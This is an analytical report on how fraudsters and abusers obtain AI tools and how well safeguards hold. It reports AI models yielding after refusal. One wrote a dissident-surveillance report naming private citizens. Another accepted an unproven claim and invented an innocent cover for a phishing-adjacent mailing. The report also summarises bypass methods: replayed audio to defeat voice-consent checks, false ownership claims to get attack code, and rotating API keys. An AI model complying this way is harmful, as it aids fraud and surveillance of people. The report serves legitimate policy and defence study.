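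The other two companies asked for more. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reports that the testers got past this by playing an existing one from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read a specific consent statement, which a fraudster would find difficult to fake unless he first cloned the voice with another company's product that had weaker checks.

A tick-box can't stop a determined liar, but these companies have other protections. Biometric Update reports that one company screens customers and blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. The blocklist should help against fake celebrity endorsements, but it doesn't protect a woman who gets a fake call from her grandson at a police station, because his voice wouldn't be on the list.

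Consumer Reports tested these products more than a year and a half ago, and some have probably changed. But in July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a complaint accusing Speechify of still relying on little more than a tick-box. The complaint also alleges that people can open accounts under false names because the company doesn't verify identities. If so, Speechify would struggle to identify a customer who misused a cloned voice, even if it kept their statement of consent. These are a campaign group's allegations, and a court may disagree.

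At least one voice-cloning system that Consumer Reports did not test also uses a tick-box. *Alania-2* (November 2026), a technical report on a Turkish system, describes two kinds of clone. For a "professional" clone, the speaker has to read aloud live, and software checks that the voice matches. For an "instant" clone, the user only has to state that the speaker agreed. The developers admit that nothing else prevents misuse of an instant clone. However, they record the statement and have not released the model's weights, so they can close an abuser's account.

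In the timber supplier example, the clerk might insist on a phone call before changing the bank details. The fraudster could take the supplier's voice from a video on its website, tick a box at a voice-cloning company and type a few friendly sentences about a new bank. The voice-cloning company would have both the voice and the script, but neither would look suspicious. The fraudster wouldn't need a jailbreak or a criminal AI service.

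The tests show how easy it is to clone a voice, but they don't measure how many frauds use cloned voices. The Consumer Federation of America says that older Americans lost $445 million to impersonation scams in 2024, eight times as much as four years earlier. That total includes losses to scammers who used their own voices or never spoke to their victims. Attributing most of the increase to voice cloning would require evidence from individual cases, and victims often can't tell whether a voice on the phone was fake.

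AI calling tools are easier to find on forums than face-swapping programs. Dupont and colleagues quote a seller on Exploit who in May 2025 advertised a system that could phone victims in several languages, speak "exactly like a real person", and ask for a one-time password or transfer the victim to a human call centre. Nobody in the quoted exchange had tested it. When a similar tool appeared in another thread, one member called the price insane and worried that its maker could have every stolen password sent to himself.

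A member of Dread was building a calling tool that he planned to give away. He said it could already respond when someone asked how to know that the call wasn't a scam. He was fine-tuning a model and running his software on a rented server, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model was open-weight. His main problem was speed, because a caller who pauses too long before every answer doesn't sound like a real person. He asked how to make the tool reply faster without paying for more computing power. A large commercial service would have solved that problem, but the company running it could have read his scripts.

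### Fake nudes from specialist sites and from Grok

In contrast with fraud, people have made fake sexual images of real people with both specialist services and a mainstream product. The threads about these images that Dupont and colleagues left out of their study came mainly from low-level forums, which suggests that making them takes little technical skill.

People who make these fakes usually rely on work that someone more skilled has already done. Hughes and colleagues describe communities that use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to alter image models on ordinary home computers. LoRA leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which takes far less computing power than retraining the whole model. The extra weights change the kind of images the model produces. They are saved in a small file that other people can download and use with an open-weight model,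 so thousands of people can use one person's work.

Most people who use LoRA have harmless purposes, such as copying a style of drawing. But the same technique can specialise an open-weight image model in sexual images, and the model's developer can't see or prevent this. A "nudify" service, which turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, can run such a model behind a website and a payment page, so its customers need no more skill than it takes to order something online.

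Bellingcat's *AnyDream* (2023) investigated a specialist service that let users make pornographic images from an uploaded picture of someone's face. Customers paid AnyDream through Stripe and PayPal, even though Stripe's rules prohibited this kind of business. Users complained that the site and its Discord server contained images of girls who looked underage. AnyDream said it had stopped using PayPal, but Bellingcat found that only weeks earlier the company had told a customer to pay through a founder's personal email address.

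Payment companies can act even when the developer of the model can't. A site that wants many customers needs a simple way to charge them, and losing card payments would put off people who don't own cryptocurrency. Payment companies have less power over someone who alters a model at home, because that person isn't selling anything.

In early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images, some of them also violent, without having to find a specialist site or alter a model. Hughes and colleagues note that the image generator's promotion explicitly offered sexualised content. The episode led to calls to ban X entirely.

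The generator was closed, so xAI could have blocked these requests. The misuse depended on what xAI had decided the product should allow, not on downloadable weights, a stolen account or a clever jailbreak. The term "compliant provider" fits such a company poorly, at least for this kind of image, because a usage policy does little if the product readily makes the images the policy should prevent.

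The two cases also differ in how quickly misuse can grow and how easily someone can stop it. A specialist service has to attract customers and find a way to take payment. Haotian AI, which sells face swaps rather than nudes, attracted only about 2,000 buyers in nearly three years. Grok was immediately available to people who already used X and might never have looked for a nudify site. But xAI could restrict the generator for all of them by changing its software. Nobody can do that to an altered open-weight model, because closing a website that uses it leaves every downloaded copy working.

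## How much AI-enabled fraud runs through each route?

No published source appears to measure the share of AI-enabled fraud that runs through each route. Police count crimes and losses, AI companies count the accounts they catch, and security companies count what offenders discuss and sell. Nobody collected these figures to compare routes, so they support a few rankings but no reliable percentages.

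### What police and fraud agencies record

The most detailed official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), IC3 received more than a million complaints in 2025, and 22,364 of them carried an AI label. The labelled complaints accounted for $893 million in losses, or about 4% of the $20.9 billion total. The table compares the labelled losses with all losses for four types of fraud, using some totals from IC3's own summary. In business email compromise, as in the timber supplier example, a fake email gets a company to pay the wrong account.

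| Type of fraud | Losses with an AI label | All reported losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 4% |
| Romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Business email compromise | over $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1% |

These differences may reflect what victims notice more than what fraudsters use. Someone who invested after watching a celebrity's endorsement may later learn that the video was fake, but a clerk who paid a false invoice has little way to tell whether AI wrote the email that requested it. Business email compromise has the lowest share, even though chatbots can easily write polite emails. Complaint data therefore probably exaggerate the importance of fake video and audio compared with AI-written text.

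According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI said its AI figures could be too low. In a separate operation in 2025, the bureau contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't yet know they were being defrauded, so they could hardly have reported which software the fraudsters used.

The label may also include frauds that involved no AI. *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), from the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, found that references to AI in scam reports had risen about 25-fold since 2022. It attributes only about half of the increase to scams that involved AI, and the rest to victims who had used tools like ChatGPT to investigate a scam. Even the first half includes scams that used AI as bait, such as fake "AI trading" bots, which a fraudster can advertise without using AI. Among crypto scams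 with active websites, 17% claimed to sell AI products.

The Consumer Federation of America estimates AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure of $893 million, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. The federation seems to have multiplied everything by the same factor to account for victims who never report. This leaves AI's share at about 4% and doesn't correct for victims who reported a fraud without noticing the AI.

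None of these figures shows which model was used or how the fraudster got access to it. Europol does briefly mention a route. After describing fraud centres that use voice chatbots to screen victims before a human takes over, it adds that criminals "frequently rely on public, jailbroken LLMs". It gives no number and attributes the information to industry intelligence, so it does not independently confirm what security companies report.

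For AI-generated child sexual abuse material, Europol says that offenders often use offline models, partly to avoid content moderation. These offenders may really use offline models more than fraudsters do, since mainstream services have much more reason to refuse such images than to refuse a polite email. The apparent difference may also reflect which computers police get to search. Police have arrested many suspects in abuse cases and may find a local model on a seized machine. Many fraud networks that target Europeans work from outside the EU, and Europol says that online records have often disappeared by the time investigators ask for them.

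Logs from offenders' own machines would be better evidence. Biasini analysed prompts from such logs, but they concern hacking and cover only cloud-based AI.

### A share of what?

Even with perfect records, each route's share of fraud would depend on what was counted. If nine fraudsters each stole $1,000 using ordinary chatbot accounts and one gang stole $91,000 using its own model, ordinary accounts would make up 90% of the operations but only 9% of the losses.

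One fraud can also use several routes. Transmit Security, which sells fraud protection, thinks offenders will rarely rely on a single model. Counting each fraud under every route it used would make the shares add up to more than 100%.

The evidence in earlier sections comes in at least seven different units:

| Unit | Example | Source | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | ChatGPT named in 32 of 61 threads about legal products | Dupont and colleagues | where the model ran, and whether anyone used it |
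| Thread | 50 of 163 threads about criminal products | Dupont and colleagues | methods that nobody needs to discuss |
| Listing | 25 advertisements for criminal chatbots | Lin and colleagues | private sales, and whether the product works |
| Service | 4 of 7 recent services with a named backend use a closed model | several security companies | careful sellers, and the number of customers |
| Account | 832 accounts banned for hacking-related misuse | Anthropic | undetected users, and users of other companies' models |
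| Payment | nearly 2,000 buyers of Haotian AI | Huxiu | free tools, and what the buyers did |
| Loss | $893 million with an AI label | SecureWorld | AI that victims didn't notice |

Counts of how often criminals discuss each model also disagree. Dupont and colleagues found ChatGPT in almost twice as many threads as DeepSeek, the next most common model. Transmit Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that people on criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model, which taken literally means 6.5 times as often. Both could be right, because Dupont and colleagues counted a thread once however often it named ChatGPT, while CrowdStrike may have counted every mention and probably covered different forums.

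### Correcting for what gets noticed

Some routes are easier to notice than others, and this affects every unit in the table. In any set of observed cases, a route's share depends on how common it is and how visible it is:

observed share ∝ true share × chance of being seen

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With only two routes, the true ratio equals the observed ratio divided by the ratio of the first route's visibility to the second's.

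Suppose that investigators find 50 AI-enabled frauds, 40 using closed models and 10 using open-weight ones. The observed split is 80 to 20. All the numbers in this table are invented, and each row would produce exactly those 50 cases:

| Visibility of closed use compared with open-weight use | True number of frauds (closed, open-weight) | Chance of being seen (closed, open-weight) | True split |
|---|---|---|---|
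| 4 times as visible | 500, 500 | 8%, 2% | 50 to 50 |
| equally visible | 800, 200 | 5%, 5% | 80 to 20 |
| half as visible | 800, 100 | 5%, 10% | 89 to 11 |

Nobody knows how likely each kind of use is to be mentioned or identified, but the formula shows how much bias it would take to eliminate a lead. In the threads that Dupont and colleagues read, closed models led open-weight families by 61 mentions to 31. That lead would disappear if using a closed model were about twice as likely to produce a mention as using an open-weight one. Among recent criminal AI services, closed backends lead four to three, and that lead would disappear if researchers were only a third more likely to identify a closed backend than an open-weight one.

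AI companies' abuse reports can't show how much AI-enabled fraud runs through each route, because someone who uses only a downloaded model has almost no chance of appearing in them. OpenAI and Anthropic could have found the same four fraud operations whether closed models accounted for a tenth of AI-enabled fraud or nearly all of it.

On forums, by contrast, a fraud that uses a closed model may produce fewer posts than one that uses a model the fraudster runs himself. Plain requests to a chatbot rarely lead to a post, while someone who wants to run his own model may need advice about graphics cards, installation and which version refuses least. If so, the true lead of closed models is larger than their lead in mentions.

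Forum counts may overstate the use of mainstream closed models, because people who run their own models for secrecy may also avoid talking about them, and ChatGPT is so famous that members mention it without using it. But both forum counts and company reports contain plenty of evidence that offenders use mainstream closed models. Because the two sources have different blind spots, they are stronger evidence together than several sources with the same blind spot would be.

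### Biases that several sources share

Private channels are a problem for nearly every source, and it's unclear which way they bias the comparison between routes. Professional gangs can afford servers and someone to maintain them, so hidden gangs might use self-hosted models more than forum members do. But the Cambodian scam groups that OpenAI caught had staff and money and still used ChatGPT.

Offenders who find a profitable method have good reason to keep it quiet. In a forum discussion of AI-generated influencers, quoted by Hughes and colleagues, one member described the few who succeed as people "who would never want to attract any attention". He said some of the others become gurus and pretend to be successful. Forum posts therefore exaggerate success and omit many of the methods that work. Sellers also exaggerate, and those who claim to have trained their own model, as Kriminal's did,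 make custom models look more common than they are.

Undercover investigators also distort the forum counts. An analyst who asks about FraudGPT adds to the apparent demand for it, and the replies might come from other analysts. This probably inflates the figures for famous criminal brands more than those for ordinary chatbots, which analysts have less reason to investigate.

Security companies benefit when a threat looks new and large, but they aren't the only source of doubtful percentages. Dupont and colleagues give the example of a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management, which claimed that 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked the claim.

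Repetition can also make a number look better supported than it is. Transmit Security cites an estimate by INTERPOL, the international police organisation, that AI-enabled fraud can be 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud. Burns Koven gave the same multiple for scams linked to AI vendors compared with other scams. Her figure measured takings, not profit, so the match could be a coincidence. But if both figures come from the same data, they count as one piece of evidence.

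The largest gap in the evidence is probably ordinary-looking requests that nobody flags, which leave little trace in company reports or forum posts. If most text-based fraud relies on such requests, both sources underestimate how much fraud runs through the simplest route, a plain request from an ordinary account.

### The route used and the route needed

A fraudster may use a route because it is convenient, even if he doesn't need it. If he uses ChatGPT to translate messages but could easily have used DeepSeek or an older open-weight model, the fraud ran through a closed model but didn't depend on it. If he runs an uncensored model because every mainstream service refuses his request, he needs something those services don't offer. A count of routes gives both cases equal weight, but closing the route would hinder the second fraudster much more than the first.

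The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much language models would help someone run a romance scam, impersonate a chief executive or steal an identity, compared with searching the web. Most gave minimal practical help. Open-weight models fine-tuned to remove their guardrails gave substantially more. Larger and newer models did not show a similar increase in helpfulness, so AISI concluded that the risk depended on safety training rather than capability.

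This is good evidence that an uncensored model helps more with openly criminal requests, but weaker evidence about what most fraudsters need. Staff in a scam centre already know how a romance scam works, so they need a chatbot for fluent Indonesian or American English, which mainstream models provide. AISI also got more help when it split a criminal task into harmless-looking questions, and many of a fraudster's requests look harmless from the start.

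Personalised phishing also seems possible with several models. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested five language models on writing phishing emails based on people's public social media posts. The models were told to write nothing if they couldn't make an email relevant and persuasive. They differed in how many emails they produced per person, but each model's emails to the same person shared few words. A fraudster who lost access to one of these models could probably have got varied emails from another, although perhaps fewer.

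Hughes and colleagues warn that laboratory tests are a poor guide to what offenders adopt, because researchers have skills and equipment that most offenders lack. A substitute that works in a laboratory may be too slow, expensive or awkward for someone with a cheap laptop. But a fraudster can easily switch from one company's free chatbot to another's in a few minutes.

For some uses, no substitute works as well. The forum members who took up Claude for programming in 2026 would lose more by switching to a small local model than someone who writes dating messages would. By contrast, the scammers who sent fake E-ZPass messages used ready-made website templates, so they may not have needed AI at all.

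### Ranking the routes

More text-based fraud probably runs through models hosted by companies than through models that offenders run themselves. Hosted chatbots are easier to use, often free, and good enough for most scam messages. Large organised groups have used them, and closed models are the most discussed on forums even though people rarely post about plain requests.

There is some evidence of self-hosting, but much less. One forum member, discussing fake sexual chats in 2025, said he had seen people give a "local AI" a profile and pictures and let it handle the messages. He thought the results were easy to spot.

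Closed models probably also write more scam text than open-weight models, though this narrower claim is a little less certain. People can use open-weight models without any set-up through DeepSeek's own app and other hosting services, and some buyers of cheap "Claude" access get Qwen or GLM instead. Both groups use a company's servers, so they count as hosted users in the first comparison but as open-weight users in this one.

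Scammers probably use ordinary ChatGPT far more than branded criminal chatbots to generate text. OpenAI's estimate implied at least roughly 600,000 scam-related uses of ChatGPT a month. According to its homepage, Kriminal received about eight messages per user. Even if users sent all of those messages in one month, Kriminal would need about 75,000 users to match the ChatGPT figure. The comparison is crude and both numbers are doubtful, but the gap is large enough that sizeable errors wouldn't close it.

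Ranking an offender's own accounts against stolen or resold ones is harder. Small-time fraudsters have little reason to pay for access when free chatbots exist, so more offenders probably use their own accounts than stolen or resold ones. Stolen or resold accounts could still produce more messages. One dating-app studio with resold access to Claude sent 2.36 million messages in two weeks, more than thousands of casual scammers might send in a year. The evidence also can't show what percentage of scam text requires a jailbreak, or whether the closed share is nearer 60% or 95%.

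A single ranking would be misleading for fake media. Live face-swapping probably runs mostly on the fraudster's own computer, as Haotian AI does. Hughes and colleagues quote a romance scammer who said he saved up for a computer and then for software. By early 2025 he was answering victims in a cloned voice and, in very specific cases, making deepfake video calls. He didn't name the software, so his account only loosely supports the ranking.

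There isn't enough evidence to tell whether cloned voices come mainly from commercial services or from downloaded models. The same is true of fake profile pictures and identity documents, although OpenAI's cases show that some come from closed models. People have used both altered open-weight models and Grok to make seriously abusive sexual images, but nobody has published comparable counts. Any single percentage for "deepfakes" would combine products that come through very different routes.

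The evidence is strong that most criminal AI services depend on someone else's model, and Rapid7 reaches the same conclusion about the market as a whole. In 2023, nine of the ten services with a well-identified backend used OpenAI's models, so closed models clearly led among the services that researchers could examine. The recent lead of four to three is small enough to support only a weak guess that closed models are still ahead.

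## Do AI companies' safeguards reduce misuse or move it?

Companies host most of the models that write scam text, so they could block much of it. How much this would reduce fraud depends on whether blocked offenders give up, open a new account, switch to a more permissive company or download a model.

Safeguards that push offenders to another model can still reduce misuse if that model is worse. In a hypothetical case, a company blocks 100 fraudsters who each send 1,000 messages a week. If 60 of them move to another model and manage 800 messages each, the weekly total falls from 100,000 to 48,000, a drop of 52%. If 95 of them move and each sends as many messages as before, the total falls by only 5%. Nobody appears to have measured how many offenders move or how much less they produce afterward. The evidence consists of forum complaints, prices, companies' accounts of bans and some attackers'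 own chat logs.

### Jailbreaks that last a week

Hughes and colleagues make the best-documented case that safeguards work. In the forum threads they read, early success with jailbreaks gave way to widespread frustration after late 2024. Working methods became hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week.

If a jailbreak lasts five days, someone who depends on it has to replace it about six times a month. Sharing it on an open forum probably shortens its life, since AI companies can read those forums too. That gives anyone with a good jailbreak a reason to keep it private, which makes it harder for beginners to get one.

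Some members turned to well-known jailbreaks for offline models, which keep working. But these models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave much worse results. Hughes and colleagues compare guardrails to "whack-a-mole" policing, in which police close services that are soon replaced, but the repeated closures still make crime harder. They think guardrails have made it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale, though they don't expect guardrails to stop a determined attacker.

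Dupont and colleagues' data for 2026 support the same conclusion. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate, and one forum member described a method that needed specialist software and two companies' models. When a member of the Exploit forum asked to buy a jailbreak for Claude, another replied that this was difficult, partly because Claude's developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for one, although he wasn't sure of the details. If he was right, anyone who found a jailbreak could sell it legally to the company that wanted to fix it.

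But complaints about broken jailbreaks don't show how much crime was prevented. Someone who complains may find another jailbreak the next day, or may never have planned a crime. Complaints may also miss people whose jailbreaks still work, since they have good reason to say nothing.

Extra costs should also matter most in schemes with thin profits, such as the e-books and padded websites that earn forum members a few hundred dollars a week. But those schemes rarely involve requests that a model would refuse, so guardrails add little to their costs.

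### What prices can show

Hughes and colleagues suggest using the price of forbidden images to judge how well guardrails work. If every mainstream image generator made fake nudes on request, few people would pay a specialist. They quote an advertisement from the second quarter of 2023 that offered one picture for $1, 10 for $8, 50 for $40 and 90 for $75. This market's existence suggests that guardrails elsewhere were blocking at least some people.

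A dollar is still a very low barrier for someone who wants to humiliate a former partner. The price also depends on competition, demand and the cost of computing, so a fall wouldn't necessarily mean guardrails had weakened. A better indicator would be the difference in price between a forbidden image and a similar permitted one, tracked over several years.

In early 2026, Grok, a mainstream product, began making sexualised images of real people with few restrictions. Prices for specialist services should have fallen as a result, but nobody appears to have published the data needed to check.

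Prices for text generation are harder to interpret. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, describes Kriminal's public price list, which had five tiers in August 2026. Kriminal's customers were paying for convenience as well as for answers that mainstream chatbots supposedly wouldn't give, and some buyers don't know what they could get for free. The price of a criminal chatbot therefore probably overstates how much guardrails hinder a well-informed offender.

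### Fear of being watched

Guardrails act on a request, but an offender may also not make one because he thinks someone will read it. Worries about being exposed through AI made up 3.2% of the labels in the study by Dupont and colleagues. Experienced members broadly agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic actively cooperate with police. One warned that Tor gives people less anonymity than they expect if they sign in to the same OpenAI account every time.

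Members usually advised one another to hide their activity better rather than stop. They recommended wording requests vaguely and removing every confidential detail, including folder names. This makes a chatbot somewhat less useful, because it can't tailor a scam to details it doesn't have. It also makes the offender harder to catch, so fear of monitoring can reduce detected misuse more than actual misuse.

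Many offenders don't seem afraid of detection. The Cambodian scam groups that OpenAI caught even used ChatGPT for their staff records. Forum members who discuss anonymity are probably more cautious than most fraudsters.

Dupont and colleagues suggest that police could make offenders more suspicious by planting stories about criminals whose AI tools exposed them, or by flooding the market with fake criminal AI services. The idea is plausible because buyers in this market already expect to be cheated. But the fake services would also make the evidence worse, because counts of listings would include police decoys.

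### Logs from attackers who kept going

Guardrails performed much worse in the logs that Biasini analysed. Most of the attackers got what they wanted without a sophisticated jailbreak, often by claiming that they owned the equipment they were targeting or had permission. This happened with several companies' models.

One man asked a model for software that would flood a target with internet traffic until it stopped working. He said he was testing the defences of his own home network, and after some questions about the target, the model wrote the software. Later requests suggested that he already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then began to refuse, but by then he had a basic version. He kept arguing with the model instead of switching to another. Another attacker switched from a restricted model to an uncensored one, which completed the task.

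The bulk-mail system in another set of logs is closer to fraud. Its operator had tens of millions of email addresses and wanted to know which still worked. The system sent each address a harmless-looking notice about a privacy policy and recorded whether the notice arrived. No filter could sensibly block requests to write such notices, because real companies send them constantly.

When the operator asked whether the project was legal, the model pointed out that many of the recipients had never signed up with his company and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". He replied that about 50 million people had once used his site. The model accepted this without proof, said the emails were accurate and invented an innocent explanation for the names of the address lists, some of which clearly referred to other companies' customers.

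Gmail caused him more trouble than the AI model did. It began limiting how many of the emails it would accept because they lacked a valid digital signature showing which domain had sent them. A limit like this works however the message was written, so an offender can't escape it by downloading a model.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers exposed these logs by accident and used mostly closed models, which is expected because the logs come from cloud-based AI. The logs probably make guardrails look weaker than they are, because an attacker who succeeded might have left months of work in them, far more than one who gave up after a single refusal.

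The forum evidence has the opposite bias, since people complain when something fails. The two sources also describe different tasks. A beginner who asks a chatbot for malware makes a request that looks criminal, while an experienced attacker can ask a coding tool for one ordinary piece of software at a time. Guardrails may well hinder the beginner but do little to stop the experienced attacker.

### Where blocked offenders go

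Forum members compare models by how often they refuse requests. Many considered DeepSeek more permissive than American models and Claude harder to jailbreak. A Dread member quoted by Dupont and colleagues said that Grok 3 would produce a method of fraud if he simply asked. Dupont and colleagues can't confirm that these comparisons are accurate, but offenders act on what they believe about a model. If one company tightens its rules, some offenders will try a competitor's model.

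The evidence for a move to open-weight models is more mixed. ReliaQuest (2026) sees offenders' preference shifting to uncensored open-weight models. It quotes a forum member who, discussing GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, complained that even the smartest model is "useless for our purposes" if he can't get around its restrictions. Flashpoint also reports that criminals now have easy access to open-source AI, but that doesn't show how many of them have given up closed models.

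In the same months, Hughes and colleagues saw forum members adopt Claude in large numbers despite its strict guardrails. Members mostly wanted it for ordinary programming, which the guardrails don't block, so they could use the better model without a jailbreak. Offenders may switch to open-weight models mainly for requests that look criminal.

The most direct evidence that controls changed offenders' behaviour comes from how they manage accounts. In May 2026, Google described offenders who registered accounts automatically, used up free trials and moved from one account to the next, using software to hide the switching. Google also analysed PROMPTSPY, malware that uses Gemini to work out where to tap on a victim's phone. Its operators could send it a new Gemini API key while it was running, which shows they had planned for Google to revoke the old one.

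These offenders responded to controls by finding another way into the same closed model. Doing so takes time and money, and the provider can detect them again. Once someone moves to a downloaded model, the provider usually can't observe their activity, with rare exceptions such as OpenAI's case of the Chinese influence campaign.

It is hard to tell from a provider's own figures whether misuse has fallen or moved. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that in Anthropic's data on accounts banned for hacking-related misuse, the use of Claude to improve phishing fell by 8.6%, and suggests that offenders had moved on to more important uses. They might also have taken their phishing to another company's model, or learned to ask for emails that didn't look like phishing. The firm acknowledges that more sophisticated offenders may avoid Anthropic's models to escape its monitoring.

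A better test would compare offenders' activity before and after a ban, using evidence from outside the AI company. For example, investigators could check whether a scam group's websites, phone numbers and cryptocurrency wallets became less active after OpenAI closed the group's accounts. If the group carried on at the same pace, it probably either moved its AI use elsewhere or didn't need the AI.

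### Matching safeguards to routes

Each safeguard affects some routes much more than others, and each has a cost for people who have done nothing wrong:

| Safeguard | Where it has most effect | Main cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | openly harmful requests to closed models, from any account or wrapper | models refuse lawful work, especially in security |
| Account-level monitoring | offenders' own accounts, and wrappers with a recognisable pattern | less privacy, and mistaken bans |
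| Identity checks | accounts registered in bulk | exclusion of people who lack accepted ID or won't share it |
| Leaked-key detection | stolen API keys | software stops working until the owner replaces the key |
| Limits on resale | resold accounts and some wrappers | lost access where the company doesn't sell directly |
| Duties on hosting platforms | downloads of uncensored open-weight models | researchers lose models they use lawfully |
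| Sharing threat information | offenders who switch between companies | one company's mistake can follow a customer to others |
| Vetted access | misuse of the strongest closed models | delays or rejection for small teams and independent researchers |

Refusals can drive legitimate users, as well as criminals, to other models. Cisco Talos calls this the "safety penalty". In July 2026, while the model-sharing website Hugging Face was investigating a break-in, its main cloud-based language model refused to analyse the forensic data. The same month, Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported that security researchers were leaving heavily restricted American models for open-source ones, some of them Chinese. Growing interest in open-weight models therefore isn't always a sign of growing misuse.

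Withdrawing a model can also close off a route, as OpenAI's retirement of Davinci did, but lawful customers lose the model too.

Monitoring whole accounts is better suited to catching fraud, because a pattern of requests can reveal fraud that a single polite email doesn't. It has led to many bans. The 832 accounts Anthropic studied were only some of those it banned for malicious hacking that year, chosen because it knew enough about them to classify their methods. But monitoring can be slow. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes Chinese security staff who used Claude to track dissidents. Claude refused to write one of their reports, then wrote it after further prompting and named 10 private citizens for the authorities to control. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions before anyone intervened.

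Identity checks make it more expensive to replace a banned account. Most of the evidence that they work is indirect. Offenders reportedly pay people up to $30 to pass a check for someone else. Hughes and colleagues also saw more discussion in 2026 of "phone farms", collections of real phones that help people get around technology companies' limits on devices. Offenders wouldn't pay for these workarounds if they could evade the checks for free. The cost is harder to bear for someone running a small scam from home than for a large scam group, which can spread it over thousands of messages.

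Speed matters most in preventing the misuse of leaked keys. Anthropic describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys. His software tested what it found and sent the working ones to a Telegram group in real time. AI companies could run similar searches and cancel exposed keys before attackers use them, or watch for sudden changes in how a customer uses a key. In the same case, an attacker used one stolen AI key for about three weeks, so there is room to respond faster. Neither measure would affect someone who uses a free chatbot under his own name.

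Limits on resale would apply to cases like the dating-app studio, which used Claude through resellers. An AI company can look for subscriptions shared by dozens of people, or require business customers to know who their users are. But Anthropic found that the operator of a banned reselling platform returned within days, so these limits need constant enforcement. They would also affect the many programmers who buy resold access only because they can't get it officially.

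Hosting platforms are among the few companies that can act against downloaded models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety features removed. The site took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained, and Stokel-Walker questions how the site applies its content policy.

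A takedown, unlike a rule on releasing weights, comes after people may have copied the model. It could still hinder beginners, who would have to find a trustworthy copy elsewhere. No published evidence shows that removing such models has reduced fraud. A requirement to remove all of them would also affect people who study how safety training fails.

Sharing information is the only measure in the table aimed at offenders who move between companies. Dupont and colleagues want governments to encourage or compel leading AI companies to monitor misuse and share what they learn, even with competitors. A lead from WhatsApp brought OpenAI to the Poipet scam centre, which is some evidence that sharing helps. Companies could share account details and payment records as well as descriptions of a scam. But a customer wrongly banned by one company might then lose access to several services without knowing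 why.

### Restricting the strongest models

Vetted access means that a company offers a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to customers it has approved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos. This lets a company keep strict refusals for the public while still giving some defenders the less restricted version, though an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large security company.

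Only one case in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models, which is consistent with restrictions working. But offenders may have been satisfied with cheaper models, or may have misused the stronger ones without Anthropic noticing. The report covers activity up to August, so it can't show how well the November arrangement works. Vetting makes an approved customer's account more valuable to a thief, so approved accounts need good protection against stolen logins and keys.

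In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that progress in open-weight models has overtaken the debate about restricting access. Tests by AISI support part of this argument. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the best open-weight model for hacking that AISI had tested, and on narrow tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. A four-month lead is short, but defenders with early access to the best closed models can use it to find and fix weaknesses. Defenders still waiting for approval have little time to do this.

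For most fraud, the length of that lead hardly matters, because scammers don't need the strongest models.

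## What does the evidence imply for releasing open-weight models?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to estimate what researchers call marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what closed models, older open-weight models and ordinary tools already allow. This is usually far less than all the harm people could do with the model. For example, a model that writes flawless phishing emails adds little risk if criminals can already get equally good ones from a free chatbot.

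The idea entered this debate mainly through two publications from 2024. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models this way. In July 2024, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, used a very similar definition. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA considered three options: restricting weights, monitoring the field while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It advised the government not to restrict weights for now.

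Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps. An analyst describes the threat and who would carry it out, assesses how serious it already is without open models, and lists existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how defences could adapt, and states what remains uncertain. The team checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. The phishing study, for example, left out existing defences. Several team members worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the steps don't favour either side.

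Later writers have mostly accepted marginal risk as the standard and argued about what to compare a release with. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American developer Thinking Machines describes how it decided to publish its Inkling models in 2026. It compared them with open-weight models already available and concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk. That is a sensible test of one release, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. If ten releases in a row each raised the harm from some kind of misuse by 5%, that harm would rise by 63% in total, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

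In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers to review each release and, from time to time, the cumulative trend. They would also require the most testing for models that surpass the best closed ones and much less for models well behind them. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models and so has a stake in the rules.

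### Phishing text and altered image models

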